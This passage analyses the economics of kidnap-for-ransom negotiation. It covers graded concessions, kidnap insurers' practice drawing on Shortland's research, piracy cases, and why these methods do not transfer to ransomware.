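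Raising an offer in shrinking steps works because holding a hostage is expensive. Suppose a family starts at $5,000 and raises its offer every two days, first by $2,000, then by $1,000, then by $500. If guarding the hostage costs $400 a day, each two-day wait costs the kidnappers $800, so they gain by waiting for the first two increases but not the third. They settle for $8,000 after four days, having spent $1,600 on guards. They profit only if planning and carrying out the kidnapping, including the risk of arrest, cost them less than $6,400. An immediate payment of $8,000 would have left them $1,600 better off.

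In The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, Shortland reports that more than 97% of kidnap victims return safely when professionals handle the case, and that firm negotiators often settle for a small fraction of the first demand. These figures are hard to reconcile with those in the example of Selten's model. If a family pays a tenth of the first demand and the hostage has at most a 3% chance of dying, *a* can't be much more than 3%. Criminals who expect to do business again seem to tolerate low offers well, as long as the offers come slowly and look sincere.

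However, these results can't be compared fairly with those of government policies. The law bars insurers from helping to pay groups designated as terrorists, so insurers' cases exclude the kidnappers most likely to kill for political reasons. Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* adds that government negotiators have no obvious spending limit and often prioritize a quick settlement.

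Insurers' ransoms have much in common with graded concession. Under graded concession, Bob would agree only to terms that leave Alice worse off than if she had never threatened him. Similarly, Shortland says that a ransom should leave kidnappers with no economic profit. Disagreement also hurts both sides, because the kidnappers must pay for guards and run risks while the hostage remains captive. The main difference is that graded concession deters people who know the schedule, whereas ransom negotiators hide how much they could pay. According to *The Price of a Life*, a chapter of Shortland's book on kidnapping, kidnappers release a hostage only when they believe they have extracted all they can. If they learned the true limit, they would hold out for it.

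With a break-even ransom, kidnappers will also still profit if their costs are lower than the negotiators assume. Pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for around $10,000, and did so for many years. That was good for the hostages, but the pirates would presumably have stopped if they had been making nothing.

Discipline is also easy to lose. For decades, Somali pirates had hijacked a few ships a year and released the crews after some months for low six-figure sums. Then nervous negotiators offered millions for faster releases, and piracy grew into a threat to world trade. Overpaying speeds up one release, but most of the harm falls on the next victims. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) explains that Lloyd's insurers limit this problem by following the same procedure and sharing information about ransoms. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017)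 points out that uninsured families and governments can still undo the insurers' work by paying too much.

Ransomware insurers have not managed to copy kidnap insurers. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, based partly on a workshop with 25 specialists in the two crimes, found that people who deal with ransomware don't agree on how to negotiate or lower ransoms, especially when criminals have copied the victim's data. The participants agreed that kidnap negotiators' methods couldn't simply be transferred to ransomware. A kidnapper must feed and guard a hostage while the family stalls, but storing stolen files costs a hacker almost nothing.
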